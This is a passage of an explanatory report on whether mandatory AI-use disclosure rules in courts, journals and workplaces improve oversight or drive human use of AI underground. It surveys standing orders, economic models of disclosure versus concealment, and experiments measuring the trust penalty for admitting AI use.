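# Do mandatory AI-use disclosure rules improve oversight or drive use underground?

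## The rules and how to tell whether they work

An AI-use disclosure rule requires people to state whether, and sometimes how, they used artificial intelligence in a piece of work. Courts, academic journals, universities and employers began to write such rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Supporters expect the statements to help judges, editors, teachers and managers catch AI errors in the work they oversee. Critics expect people to keep using AI and stop admitting it.

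*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, a study by two Peking University researchers (He and Bu, 2025), includes such a statement. They wrote that they had used ChatGPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the policies into categories, Claude to check the logic, and other models to polish some of the prose. They added that people had reviewed all the final outputs, and they took "full responsibility" for the polished text. A reviewer who doubts the sorting can see that a language model did the first pass and ask how the authors checked it, and the authors can no longer blame the software for a mistake.

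Much of the worry behind the rules concerns fabricated citations, which are references to sources that do not exist. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. When a lawyer asks for a supporting case, a model can produce a plausible name, volume and page number for a decision that no court ever issued. Judges usually call this a hallucination, though that term is broader. Fabricated citations take almost no effort to produce and a good deal to check. In the *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Magistrate Judge David Horan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas quoted another court's complaint that such fiction "takes inordinately longer to respond to than to create".

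### Four kinds of rule

An overseer is whoever is meant to act on a statement about AI, such as a judge, editor, teacher, manager or regulator. Overseers have told people to disclose AI use, to certify that someone has checked the work, to verify the work, or to keep AI out of it.

Disclosure rules range from a single line to a detailed record. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), a lawyer who prepares a brief with generative AI, meaning software that produces new text or images from a prompt, "must disclose this fact on the first page". The judge may then ask which parts of the brief were prepared with AI. The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS, 2026) requires disclosure of the provider and version of each tool ("ChatGPT" alone is not enough), the task each one performed, and who reviewed the output.

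A certification rule requires a signed statement that someone has checked the work, or its AI-generated part. Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires every filing in her Colorado court to include a certificate "regarding the use, or non-use," of generative AI, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. Those who used AI must also certify that a person checked the AI-generated language for accuracy and that every cited authority exists.

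Verification means checking the work itself, whoever or whatever wrote it, for example by confirming that each cited case exists. New York's court administrators favour this approach. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since June, lawyers and parties "should not be required" to disclose AI use because their duties already apply to everything they submit. Individual judges may still write their own rules, but the administrators steer them towards a model text. It requires anyone who uses AI to "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, and it treats their ordinary signature on the paper as a promise that they did so. Employers face the same choice between disclosure and verification. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Debevoise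 & Plimpton, discuss whether companies should make staff disclose AI use, given that many already make them review what AI produces.

Prohibitions are the shortest rules to write. In *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, Judge Christopher Boyko barred lawyers and self-represented parties in his Ohio court from using AI to prepare filings, with penalties up to dismissal of the case. He exempted legal databases and ordinary search engines. He also required all parties to tell him immediately if they discover AI use in any document in their case. This adds a second way for AI use to come to light, which is exposure by someone other than the user.

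Overseers combine these forms and switch between them. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* describes the statement required in Miami-Dade, Florida's largest trial circuit, which discloses AI use ("Generative artificial intelligence was used in the preparation of this filing") and certifies that the signer has checked every citation. In western North Carolina, the required certificate works as a ban. Michelle Yeary, who surveyed such orders for a law blog, says signers must certify that nobody used AI for research, apart from the AI inside standard legal databases. The *Annals of Mathematics* has switched from a ban to disclosure. He and Bu recorded that in January 2025 it refused papers "generated using AI products". Its current *Submission Guidelines* require an AI declaration with every manuscript, and authors must identify any idea or proof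 that AI contributed.

### Who has to act

A simple disclosure rule requires a statement only from people who used AI, so an overseer who reads a paper without one cannot tell whether the writer used no AI or failed to disclose it. The Texas court added that anyone who files a brief without the disclosure is certifying that no part of it came from generative AI, so a user who says nothing has made a false representation to the court. Judge Wang solves the same problem by requiring non-users to sign a statement too.

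Certification need not reveal whether a lawyer used AI. Lawyers who appear before Brantley Starr, a federal judge in northern Texas, sign a *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, which states that either generative AI will draft no part of any filing or a human will check whatever it drafts. Lawyers who avoid AI and lawyers who check its output can both sign honestly, so the judge doesn't learn whether they used it. According to the National Law Review, certificates like this are the most common approach among the civil judges of New York County, though many of those judges also ask which program the lawyer used and where.

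Ontario went further and wrote rules that don't mention AI at all. Since December 2024, *O. Reg. 384/24* (2024) has required a lawyer who files a factum (a written argument) to certify that every authority cited in it is authentic. The province presumes that a case is authentic if it appears on a court or government website or in CanLII, the free Canadian legal database, so in practice the lawyer looks it up. *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026), in force since September, adds that every quotation must be accurate and extends the certification requirement to people who represent themselves. Lawyers sign the same statement whether they draft by hand or paste from a chatbot, so the rules give them no reason to hide using one. The drawback is that careful people do paperwork because of careless ones, and the judge gets no hint about where to look.

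Some lawyers consider any such certificate redundant because their signature already vouches for what they file. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed an AI certificate in November 2023 and dropped it in June 2024, after many lawyers made that objection in public comments, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). An Ontario judge, in a ruling discussed in the law firm Torkin Manes' *AI Gone Awry*, said that the province's certificate exists "specifically to remind counsel of their obligation" to check their cases. The redundancy objection does not settle whether signing a specific sentence on the day of filing changes behaviour more than a general duty does, which is an empirical question.

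One problem with disclosure rules is deciding what counts as use. The UNC librarians point out that Lexis and Westlaw, the main legal databases, have used AI to order search results for decades, so a lawyer under a rule that covers any "use of AI" may break it without knowing. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), from Canada's Federal Court, requires parties to declare text that AI generated, but not AI suggestions that a person considered and then typed in. Two lawyers could therefore file the same paragraph with the same AI help, and only one would have to declare it.

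Employers' rules often serve another purpose. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) instruct staff to record "at least one instance" of their AI use on a city form, so that the city can improve its training. An earlier version told them to record their use as it happened. One instance per person may help with training, but a manager can't use it to identify which memos need closer checking. The City of San Francisco instead ties disclosure to the stakes and expects it for "public-facing or sensitive work". It also keeps an inventory of the AI tools that staff use, which falls under a separate group of rules on what organisations must report.

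### From a statement to a caught error

The case for disclosure depends on users admitting that they used AI, and on overseers then checking those filings or papers more closely and finding errors they would otherwise have missed. It also depends on users taking more care before they submit because they expect the closer check.

The Canadian declaration fits the early part of this chain well. It goes in the first paragraph of the document and can name the paragraphs that AI generated, so a judge or an opponent knows where to start checking. Its stated purpose is to notify them "so that they can govern themselves accordingly". The court also offers a modest safe harbour by promising that a declaration will not, in itself, count against the person who makes it.

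Such a promise probably cannot be complete. If overseers look harder at declared work, people who declare have more of their mistakes found than people who stay silent, so honesty puts them at a disadvantage even when everyone behaves fairly. This is part of the disclosure penalty, the trust, credit or reward that someone loses by admitting AI use when the work is the same either way. The judge's promise also does not bind the other side. Yeary advises lawyers to treat disclosure orders as "litigation tools" and to read their opponents' certifications closely for grounds for attack.

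The middle of the chain depends on the overseer having time. Chief Judge Ariana Fajardo Orshan, who issued the Miami-Dade order, wrote that "the Court should not have to parse case citations" to find out whether cases exist. Her order relies on the last link, in which signing the statement makes the filer check, and that link could work even if no judge ever read the statement. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* doubted the chain enough not to ask for disclosure. According to He and Bu, its editors told authors that the office could not screen for AI use consistently.

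An overseer can also look for errors directly instead of relying on authors to disclose AI use. Under the policy that CERN Courier (2026) describes, arXiv, where physicists and mathematicians post papers before peer review, suspends authors for a year when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. A detection algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can complain about those it misses. Even one invented reference counts heavily. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, quotes the reasoning: if the authors did not check what the model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

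### What to measure

Four quantities matter in judging any of these rules: how much people use AI, how often they disclose it, how many errors they make, and how many of those errors overseers catch.

Disclosures cannot show how much people use AI, because some people may be evading the rule. Researchers need a measure that does not depend on what users tell the overseer. Options include the usage logs that software keeps automatically, anonymous surveys, and statistical tests for AI-style wording, each of which has its own faults.

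The disclosure rate is the share of people who disclose their AI use among those who used AI in a piece of work. Suppose 40 of a journal's 100 authors use AI and 4 of them disclose it, a rate of 10 per cent. The next year, 80 use it and 6 disclose it. The journal now has 50 per cent more disclosures, but the rate has fallen to 7.5 per cent.

These quantities can change independently. If editors never read the statements, the disclosure rate could rise to 100 per cent without anyone finding more errors. Lawyers could also leave the disclosure box blank but, having seen it, go back and check the cases they cited. A low disclosure rate is a bad sign for honesty, but what it means for accuracy depends on whether the rule leads anyone to check the work.

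### Two meanings of "underground"

People who say that disclosure rules drive AI use underground may mean that people ignore the rule and go on using AI, or that the rule makes people hide use they would otherwise have mentioned. Both involve concealment, which means using AI and not saying so where a rule or a direct question calls for it. If people merely ignore the rule, the overseer knows as much as she did before it existed, but if the rule makes them hide their AI use, she knows less and would do better to repeal it.

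The share of people who hide their AI use under a disclosure rule doesn't show whether the rule works. In an office where 100 people use AI, for example, 20 might fill in a new disclosure form and 80 might not. The form quadrupled disclosure if only 5 had told their manager before it existed, but reduced disclosure if 30 had. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with people under no rule or under a different one, such as a ban or an Ontario-style certificate.

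Comparing one year with the next can't isolate a rule's effect, because AI use and attitudes to it are changing anyway. It is better to assign the rule at random or compare places that adopted it at different times. Disclosure statements may also become less common because some people stopped using AI, and only an independent measure of use can distinguish them from people who are hiding it.

Shadow AI, the use of AI at work without the employer's knowledge or approval, shows why the baseline matters. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, gave several reasons for it in a 2024 book that Esquire Solutions summarises. Some workers face a ban, some believe that people think less of work once they know AI produced it, and some fear that their employer will replace them. The motives other than the ban would exist even in an office with no AI policy. A disclosure rule could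 strengthen them by forcing workers to admit they use AI, or weaken them by making the admission routine. Esquire Solutions expects them to weaken in law firms, where it thinks court orders will start conversations that partners should already be having.

### Why counting caught errors is not enough

Court rulings and retraction notices leave a public trail, so it is tempting to judge the rules by the number of fabricated citations that come to light. That number is a product of several things:

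caught errors = filings × share that use AI × errors per AI-assisted filing × share of errors that someone notices

A disclosure rule that works as intended lowers the third factor, the fabrication rate, because users take more care, and raises the fourth, the detection rate, because overseers look harder. These changes push the public count in opposite directions. For example, if a fifth of 10,000 filings are AI-assisted, with one fabricated citation for every ten of those, there are 200 fabrications. If judges and opponents notice a tenth of them, 20 come to light. If a rule then halves the fabrications to 100 and leads judges to catch half of them, the public count rises from 20 to 50, and newspapers could report a worsening problem even though fabrications have halved.

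The count of fabrications that judges notice can mislead the other way too. Suppose the rule leads users to hide their AI use, and judges check filings without an AI statement less carefully. If fabrications rise to 300 and judges notice one in twenty, the count drops to 15. Or if the rule does nothing while AI use doubles, the count doubles too.

An auditor can avoid depending on what overseers happen to notice by drawing filings at random, including those with no AI statement, and looking up every citation. This measures errors per filing directly. It works best for fabricated citations, because real cases are, with rare exceptions, in the databases. Recognizing that a brief misdescribes a real case takes a lawyer, and two lawyers may disagree. The auditor would also need a comparable sample from courts without the rule, because models, lawyers and checking software change from year to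 year whether or not a court adopts a rule.

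## Models of when people disclose and what an overseer gains

A person who has used AI and faces a disclosure rule can weigh what she loses by admitting it against what she risks by hiding it. Economists have formulas for how likely exposure must be, and how heavy the sanction, for disclosure to be the better choice. The overseer's gain can be calculated with simple arithmetic as the number of extra errors she finds by checking work with disclosed AI use instead of checking at random.

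### Hide it or admit it

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform such as YouTube that requires creators to label AI-generated content. Each creator produces one item and can make it by hand, use AI and conceal it, or use AI and disclose it. The platform's detection software sometimes misses concealed AI use.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | quality of AI-generated content, where content made by hand has quality 1 |
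| c | cost of making the content by hand |
| δ | fraction of that cost that remains when the creator uses AI |
| r | share of the revenue that the platform keeps |
| β | probability that the software classifies an item correctly |
| f | fraction of its value that AI content keeps once viewers know about the AI |
| k | further fraction that survives if the platform, instead of the creator, reveals the AI use |
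| p | penalty if the platform detects concealed AI use |

Revenue rises with the quality that viewers perceive, so the three choices pay:

- no AI: (1 − r) − c
- concealed AI: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc
- disclosed AI: (1 − r)fv − δc

A creator who discloses AI use earns on fv for certain. A creator who conceals it earns on the full v if the software misses the AI, which happens with probability 1 − β. If the software catches it, viewers mark the content down twice, once for the AI and once for the concealment, and the platform deducts the penalty.

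Both ways of using AI cost δc and pay the same commission, so those terms drop out of the comparison. Disclosing pays at least as well as concealing when

fv ≥ β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v

which rearranges to

(1 − f)v ≤ β[(1 − fk)v + p]

The left side is the disclosure penalty, which the creator is certain to incur if she admits using AI. The right side is what she loses if the platform exposes her, multiplied by the chance that it does. Models of legal compliance often take this form. In the model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company complies when compliance costs less than the probability of detection times the sum of the fine and its other losses.

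For example, AI content might be as good as human work (v = 1) but keep 70 per cent of its value when viewers know about the AI (f = 0.7), and 80 per cent of that if the platform had to expose it (k = 0.8). The creator then loses 0.3 by disclosing and 0.44 plus the penalty if exposed. If the software catches 60 per cent of concealed use (β = 0.6), a penalty above 6 per cent of the content's value makes disclosure the better choice. If it catches only 10 per cent (β = 0.1), the penalty has to exceed 2.56 times the content's value.

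The second case goes beyond the paper. Wu and colleagues assume that β is above one half, because their software is equally accurate on AI and human work and would otherwise do worse than a coin toss. But the same comparison applies to an overseer without software, such as a judge who happens to notice concealed AI use in one brief out of ten.

Many overseers could not impose a penalty of 2.56. If the most they can do is reject the work, a user who is caught loses its whole value, and with these numbers she does better by disclosing only if she expects to be caught at least 30 per cent of the time. Overseers who catch less than that need sanctions that go beyond the single piece of work, such as a suspension or a professional complaint.

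Repeated AI use does not by itself strengthen the incentive to disclose. A lawyer who conceals AI use in ten briefs, each with a 10 per cent chance of exposure, has a 65 per cent chance of being exposed at least once. But she also avoids the disclosure penalty ten times, so the balance for each brief stays the same unless one exposure also has consequences for the others, for example because judges go back over her old filings.

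### What the platform's rule achieves

Some audiences mind AI more than others, so Wu and colleagues let f vary between creators. In their model, when AI is good enough that some creators use it secretly while others still work by hand, the creators with the most hostile audiences avoid AI, those with the most tolerant audiences disclose it, and those in between conceal it.

As AI improves, the platform's best penalty falls from a level that prevents all concealment to one that tolerates some, and then to zero once AI is so good that nobody works by hand. Some creators disclose even then, because the software might detect their AI use and viewers would punish them for concealing it. With the paper's illustrative values (β = 0.6, k = 0.8), its formulas imply that 23 per cent of creators disclose at that stage and the rest conceal. Even so, the share of AI content labelled by the creator or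 the software rises from 60 to 69 per cent.

A disclosure rule raises transparency throughout the model, where transparency means one minus the probability that AI content appears without a label. This is partly because, without a rule, no creator in the model labels her AI content, since a label can only lower its value and the platform does not punish silence. Disclosure starts at zero, so a rule cannot reduce it. The model therefore covers people who ignore a rule, but it cannot show a rule leading people to hide AI use that they would otherwise have mentioned.

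The rule also lowers creators' total profit, and it benefits the platform only when AI's value and its cost savings are both moderate. If AI content is poor, the rule mainly discourages people from making it, which brings the platform little. If AI content is excellent, the discounts and penalties apply to work that viewers would have enjoyed. The rule also leads some creators to go back to working by hand, which raises overall quality when AI does worse than people and lowers it when AI does better.

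These results about what suits the platform do not apply to a court, because the platform in the model seeks revenue and a judge wants accurate filings. A filer does face the creator's choice between disclosing and concealing, as long as the filer has something to lose by admitting AI use. How much people lose in practice has to be measured with experiments and market data. For example, *How to Disclose?* (Ning Wang, 2026) estimates that mandatory disclosure on Kickstarter cut the funds raised by AI projects by 39.8 per cent.

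### What honest flags are worth

In an invented example, a court receives 1,000 filings. Lawyers used AI in 400 of them, and 20 of those 400 contain a fabricated citation. The judge has time to check 40 filings.

If she picks her 40 at random from all 1,000, she finds 0.8 fabrications on average (40 × 20/1,000). If all 400 AI users disclose and she picks her 40 from that group, she finds 2 on average (40 × 20/400), two and a half times as many for the same amount of work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that data protection auditors likewise concentrate their limited inspections where problems are likely.

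If only 40 lawyers disclose, and they are the careful ones, with a fabricated citation in 2 per cent of their filings, the judge checks all 40 filings and finds 0.8 fabrications on average. The other 960 filings contain the remaining 19.2, which is also 2 per cent, so disclosure no longer helps her choose which filings to check.

A low disclosure rate alone does not cause this. If the 40 disclosers were typical AI users, with errors in 5 per cent of their filings, the judge would find 2 fabrications, the same number as under full disclosure. The gain depends on who discloses. Lawyers who read a judge's standing order closely probably also read their citations closely. If so, a weakly enforced rule would mostly draw disclosures from the lawyers whose work least needs checking.

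The gain also shrinks as AI use spreads, even if everybody is honest. With 800 AI users and the same 5 per cent error rate, the filings contain 40 fabrications. Random checks find 1.6 and checks among disclosers still find 2. Once every lawyer uses AI, a statement that they used it doesn't help an overseer choose what to check, although a statement of how they used it might.

Relying on honest flags can also weaken the incentive to disclose. If a judge trusts the flags and spends all 40 checks on flagged filings, a lawyer who stays silent faces no check. In the condition above, β falls to zero and no penalty makes disclosure worthwhile. If the judge instead keeps half her checks for the 600 silent filings, she finds only 1 fabrication among the disclosers, and each silent filing has a 1 in 30 chance of being checked. With the same f and k as before, the penalty for concealment would have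 to be 8.56 times the value of the work. Even that penalty would be too low, because looking up citations exposes concealed AI use only when a citation is false, so a careful lawyer who conceals her AI use runs almost no risk of being caught this way.

Targeted checks may still improve the work of people who disclose. Each of the 400 honest users faces a 10 per cent chance of a check, compared with 4 per cent under random checking, so they have more reason to look up their cases first. The higher chance of a check also adds to their disclosure penalty.

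### The risk to unflagged work

An overseer may read a filing less carefully because it carries no flag. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) includes a small model of this kind of reader, who can ignore a result, trust it, or verify it. She verifies only when her confidence in the result is middling. If it is probably wrong, checking isn't worth the effort, and if her confidence exceeds 1 − c_v/D, she trusts it without checking. Here c_v is the effort of checking and D is the damage from trusting a false result.

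In the invented court, suppose a check takes the judge one hour and a missed fabrication eventually takes up 80 hours of the court's time. A check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fabrication exceeds 1 in 80, or 1.25 per cent. Without a rule, the chance is 2 per cent for every filing, so she checks as many as she can. If there is a rule and she believes people follow it, she assumes the risk in silent filings is close to zero and stops checking them. If 360 of the 400 AI users have stayed silent, their true risk is more than 5 per cent.

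Suppose ordinary reading also reveals 5 per cent of the fabrications that the judge does not deliberately check for. Without a rule, she then catches 0.8 by checking and about 1 by reading, or 1.8 in all. If a rule brings in only the 40 careful disclosers, and she reads the silent filings a little faster and notices 3 per cent instead, the total drops to 1.4.

It is uncertain whether readers relax in this way. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect" in earlier research on credibility warnings. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after someone explains the labelling policy. But Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of news labels by Sietsema and colleagues in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. Judges and journal editors, who read sceptically as part of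 their job, might respond differently from the participants in this research.

### Why silence ought to give people away

An older argument in economics implies that concealment should disappear even without a disclosure rule. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. He can say as much or as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since with three apples he would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

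Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot falsify them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything relevant. Economists call this unravelling.

To apply the argument to the 1,000 filings, suppose readers value a filing at 1 if the lawyer used no AI and at 0.7 if she did. If no one discloses, readers who know that 40 per cent of lawyers use AI value each filing at 0.88. The 600 lawyers who used none can raise that to 1 by saying so. Once they have, only AI users remain silent, so readers value a silent filing at 0.7 and a user loses nothing by admitting her use. Users who checked every citation then have a reason to say that too, and eventually readers take silence to mean unchecked AI output.

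The argument fails for AI use mainly because it assumes that nobody can lie. Grossman's buyer can open the box and count the apples for free, but a judge cannot tell from a brief whether AI drafted it. A lawyer who used AI can sign the same "no AI" statement as one who did not. If all 400 users sign it, the statement is worth 0.88, the same as silence was. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) classes self-declared AI labels as "conventional signals", which are only as reliable as the social enforcement behind them, unlike signals that are too hard to fake.

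Buyers must also know that the seller is holding something back. Milgrom pointed out that his result requires them to be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the case where investors cannot tell whether a manager has any news. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for managers with none. Under a simple disclosure rule, AI users who stay silent likewise pass for non-users. The Texas and Colorado courts rule out that kind of silence, but a user can still lie to them.

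Unravelling is also harder when people do not know what their audience wants. Grossman's buyers all prefer more apples, but a client who pays by the hour may welcome AI use that a judge distrusts, and a lawyer in front of a new judge may not know which attitude to expect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives the example of a politician who cannot tell whether voters would rather see a high or a low income on his tax return. This uncertainty alone does not stop unravelling, because people could still rank disclosures by how well they expect them to be received on average. But a lawyer who fears a hostile reaction more than she values a friendly one may prefer to say nothing.

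Readers who treat AI use as a bad sign may have sound reasons. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who produce work such as cover letters to prove their ability. In the model, less able people save more effort with AI and start using it on easier tasks, so an employer who learned which applicants used AI would also learn something about their ability. Promising fair treatment would not remove this disclosure penalty, because the reader's inference is reasonable.

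Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. Participants disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Overseers rarely get that feedback, since a judge who never checks a filing that discloses no AI use does not find out whether AI was used.

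Markets for ordinary goods show a similar pattern. According to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Makers of healthier foods volunteered nutrition information that others left out, and mandatory labels helped by making the bad attributes visible. This supports mandates, but laboratories can check nutrition labels. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) calls for academic disclosure that is mandatory, standardised and verifiable, because the burden falls on the person who discloses while the whole research system benefits. Journals can make disclosure mandatory and standardised by changing a form, but they have no comparable way to verify it without access to usage logs.

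### What the models leave out

The creators in these models know the rule, know whether they have broken it and choose whatever pays best. Real people also disclose out of honesty or habit. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, allows for honesty in a model of economists who write papers together. An author gains from disclosing when

b − (s/n)(1 − q) > 0

where b is the personal cost of withholding the truth, s is the reputational loss from being the person who used AI, n is the number of authors, and q is the probability that readers already attach to AI use in a paper that says nothing. With b = 0.1, s = 1 and q = 0.2, a solo author comes out 0.7 behind and stays silent. In a team of ten, the stigma is spread so thinly that each author comes out 0.02 ahead. A solo author would disclose too if readers were 95 per cent sure that silent papers used AI, which is the unravelling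 argument again.

A mild dislike of lying would be enough to make someone disclose when concealment has only a slightly higher payoff. In the earlier example with β = 0.6 and no penalty, the payoff from concealment is only 0.036 higher than from disclosure. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.256, about a quarter of the value of the work, so a person would disclose only if honesty were worth that much to them.

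Fourie tested the prediction about team size on economics working papers. Contrary to the prediction, solo authors disclosed more often than teams in the raw data, but the difference disappeared when he compared papers by the same economist. He suggests that large teams may contain more people who object to disclosing, which would hide or reverse the predicted effect. Record-keeping habits also make the results harder to interpret, since authors who write long acknowledgements may mention AI for the same reason they thank every research assistant.

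None of these formulas accounts for people who don't know the rule. A lawyer who has not read the judge's standing order does not weigh p against f, so a higher penalty cannot change what she does, but a question on the filing form might. Authors who submit to several journals with different policies may also not know which rule applies.

Even people who know a disclosure rule can be unsure whether it applies to them. Wu and colleagues treat AI use as a yes-or-no matter, but rules often leave it unclear what counts, and Fourie notes that light editing need not prompt a disclosure. A writer who is unsure can leave the box blank in good faith, and a court's or journal's records would not distinguish her from someone who weighed the odds and decided to hide their AI use.

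## Experiments on what disclosure costs the person who discloses

In the models, whether people disclose or conceal AI use depends on how much value their work loses once its audience knows about the AI. Experimenters can measure that loss by giving two groups the same work and telling only one that AI helped make it. Any difference in the ratings is due to the disclosure.

### How much trust people lose

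Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Participants judged professors, supervisors, subordinates, analysts, artists and investment funds, and in all 13 experiments they trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an article from their university, reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants and gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

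Trust still fell when the researchers softened the disclosure to state that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. This is awkward for certification rules, because under many of them, lawyers certify roughly that they used AI and checked the result.

Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, even though people might have credited volunteers for candour or excused those who were following a rule. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether using AI is a proper way to do the job. They also argue that people trust a human who discloses AI help less than they trust an AI system working alone, because it is unclear who is responsible for what when a human and a machine work together.

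Only exposure by a third party, for instance through an AI detector, reduced trust more than admitting AI use did. Whether disclosure is the better choice therefore depends, as in Wu and colleagues' model, on how likely exposure is. Suppose trust is all that is at stake and a discloser keeps 82 per cent of it. If exposure would reduce trust by a further fifth, to about 66 per cent, she does better by disclosing only if she puts the chance of exposure above 52 per cent. If exposure would reduce it by only a further twentieth, to about 78 per cent, the threshold rises to 81 per cent.

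Long and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found a similar ordering among 1,500 people who read public health messages. Disclosing AI use up front made the message less credible, and readers retained 17 per cent less of the information, but the institution's standing did not suffer. Revealing the AI use afterwards substantially damaged the institution's trustworthiness. However, readers who were not told did not suspect AI in a professional-quality message, so an institution that did not disclose would have faced little risk of detection by its readers alone.

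These are ratings by strangers of people they will never meet, and a low rating has no consequences for the rater. The size of the penalty also depends on what disclosure is compared with. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, gave 547 people an email or social media post by someone called JT and said that JT had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had left it entirely to AI. Readers found the text less trustworthy and less authentic when AI was involved, and were less willing to rely on it. But readers in the no-AI group were told explicitly that JT had written the text alone, and had every reason to believe it. A lawyer or job applicant who says nothing about AI does not get that much credit, at least where readers have begun to assume that everyone uses it.

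The same participants said disclosing AI use was important, so audiences can apparently want a disclosure rule and still punish people who follow it.

### Ratings of colleagues and their work

People at work are often judged by someone who has some power over them. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and the experiments found that others did see them that way.

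According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, people judged AI users more harshly than workers who turned to a colleague or to other software, so it is hard to attribute the penalty to a general dislike of getting help. An earlier version of the work, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), included a hiring task in which the evaluators' choices had consequences for them. Evaluators who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

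The expected penalty matters as much as the actual one, because people act on their expectations when they decide whether to disclose AI use. Reif and colleagues found that the stigma workers feared was real, so an employer can't remove the fear by telling them it is mistaken.

Software engineers show the same bias when they review code. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical code and varied only what they were told about how the engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower, and the gap was larger for women and older workers. A uniform disclosure rule would therefore penalise some people more than others for the same admission.

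Atlassian ran the most recent large experiment of this type in March and April 2026. It sells software for teams and has an interest in offices that welcome AI, which is relevant to its recommendation that leaders celebrate AI use. It asked 961 full-time US knowledge workers to evaluate an email summarising a business proposal. A short note about how a colleague had done the work either did not mention AI or disclosed its use, and the disclosures varied in detail and motive.

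Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a high-visibility project if the colleague disclosed AI use. Atlassian's headline is that they rated the discloser "10x lazier", but a ratio like that is hard to interpret by itself, since a rise from 1 to 10 per cent is also tenfold. The comparison of motives is clearer. When the colleague said AI had saved time, 43 per cent of participants would recommend them, compared with 51 per cent when the colleague said they had used it to support the team and the client. Both figures were lower than for the colleague who never mentioned AI.

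*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is smaller but closer to a real overseer's job. The researchers hired two master's students with consulting experience as junior analysts. The analysts wrote four research briefs without a language model, then reworked all four with ChatGPT 3.5. Each brief answered a potential client's request for a proposal. Ninety-two mid-level managers at a major consulting firm rated both versions of one or two briefs. The managers were split between two classrooms, and only those in one were told which version was which.

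Without disclosure, the managers could not tell whether the analysts had used ChatGPT: 78 per cent thought they had for the assisted version, and 73 per cent thought so for the unassisted one. Disclosure changed these figures to 84 and 44 per cent, so it did inform the managers, but 44 per cent still disbelieved a true statement that the analysts had not used ChatGPT. If that is typical, many readers will not believe an honest "no AI" certificate.

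Managers who did not know the source rated the ChatGPT version 0.39 points higher on a seven-point quality scale. Among informed managers the advantage was 0.17 points, which was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that analysts may lose the benefit of ChatGPT by disclosing it. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either, so this experiment with 92 managers does not prove that disclosure affects quality ratings.

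The effect on perceived effort is much clearer. Informed managers estimated that the ChatGPT version had taken about a quarter fewer hours than the unassisted one, while uninformed managers' estimates for the two versions did not differ significantly. The assisted version had actually taken longer in total, because the analysts built it on top of the finished original. The managers' guess would often be right in an ordinary office, but in a business that prices work by the hour, it hurts an analyst if her manager believes she spent less time.

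Managers who worried most about errors and leaks of confidential information were less inclined to forbid ChatGPT once they knew when analysts were using it, although disclosure did not make managers more willing overall to authorise it. A disclosure rule might therefore persuade an employer who is considering a ban on AI to allow it, but the individual analyst would still be worse off for disclosing.

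### Where the penalty is small or missing

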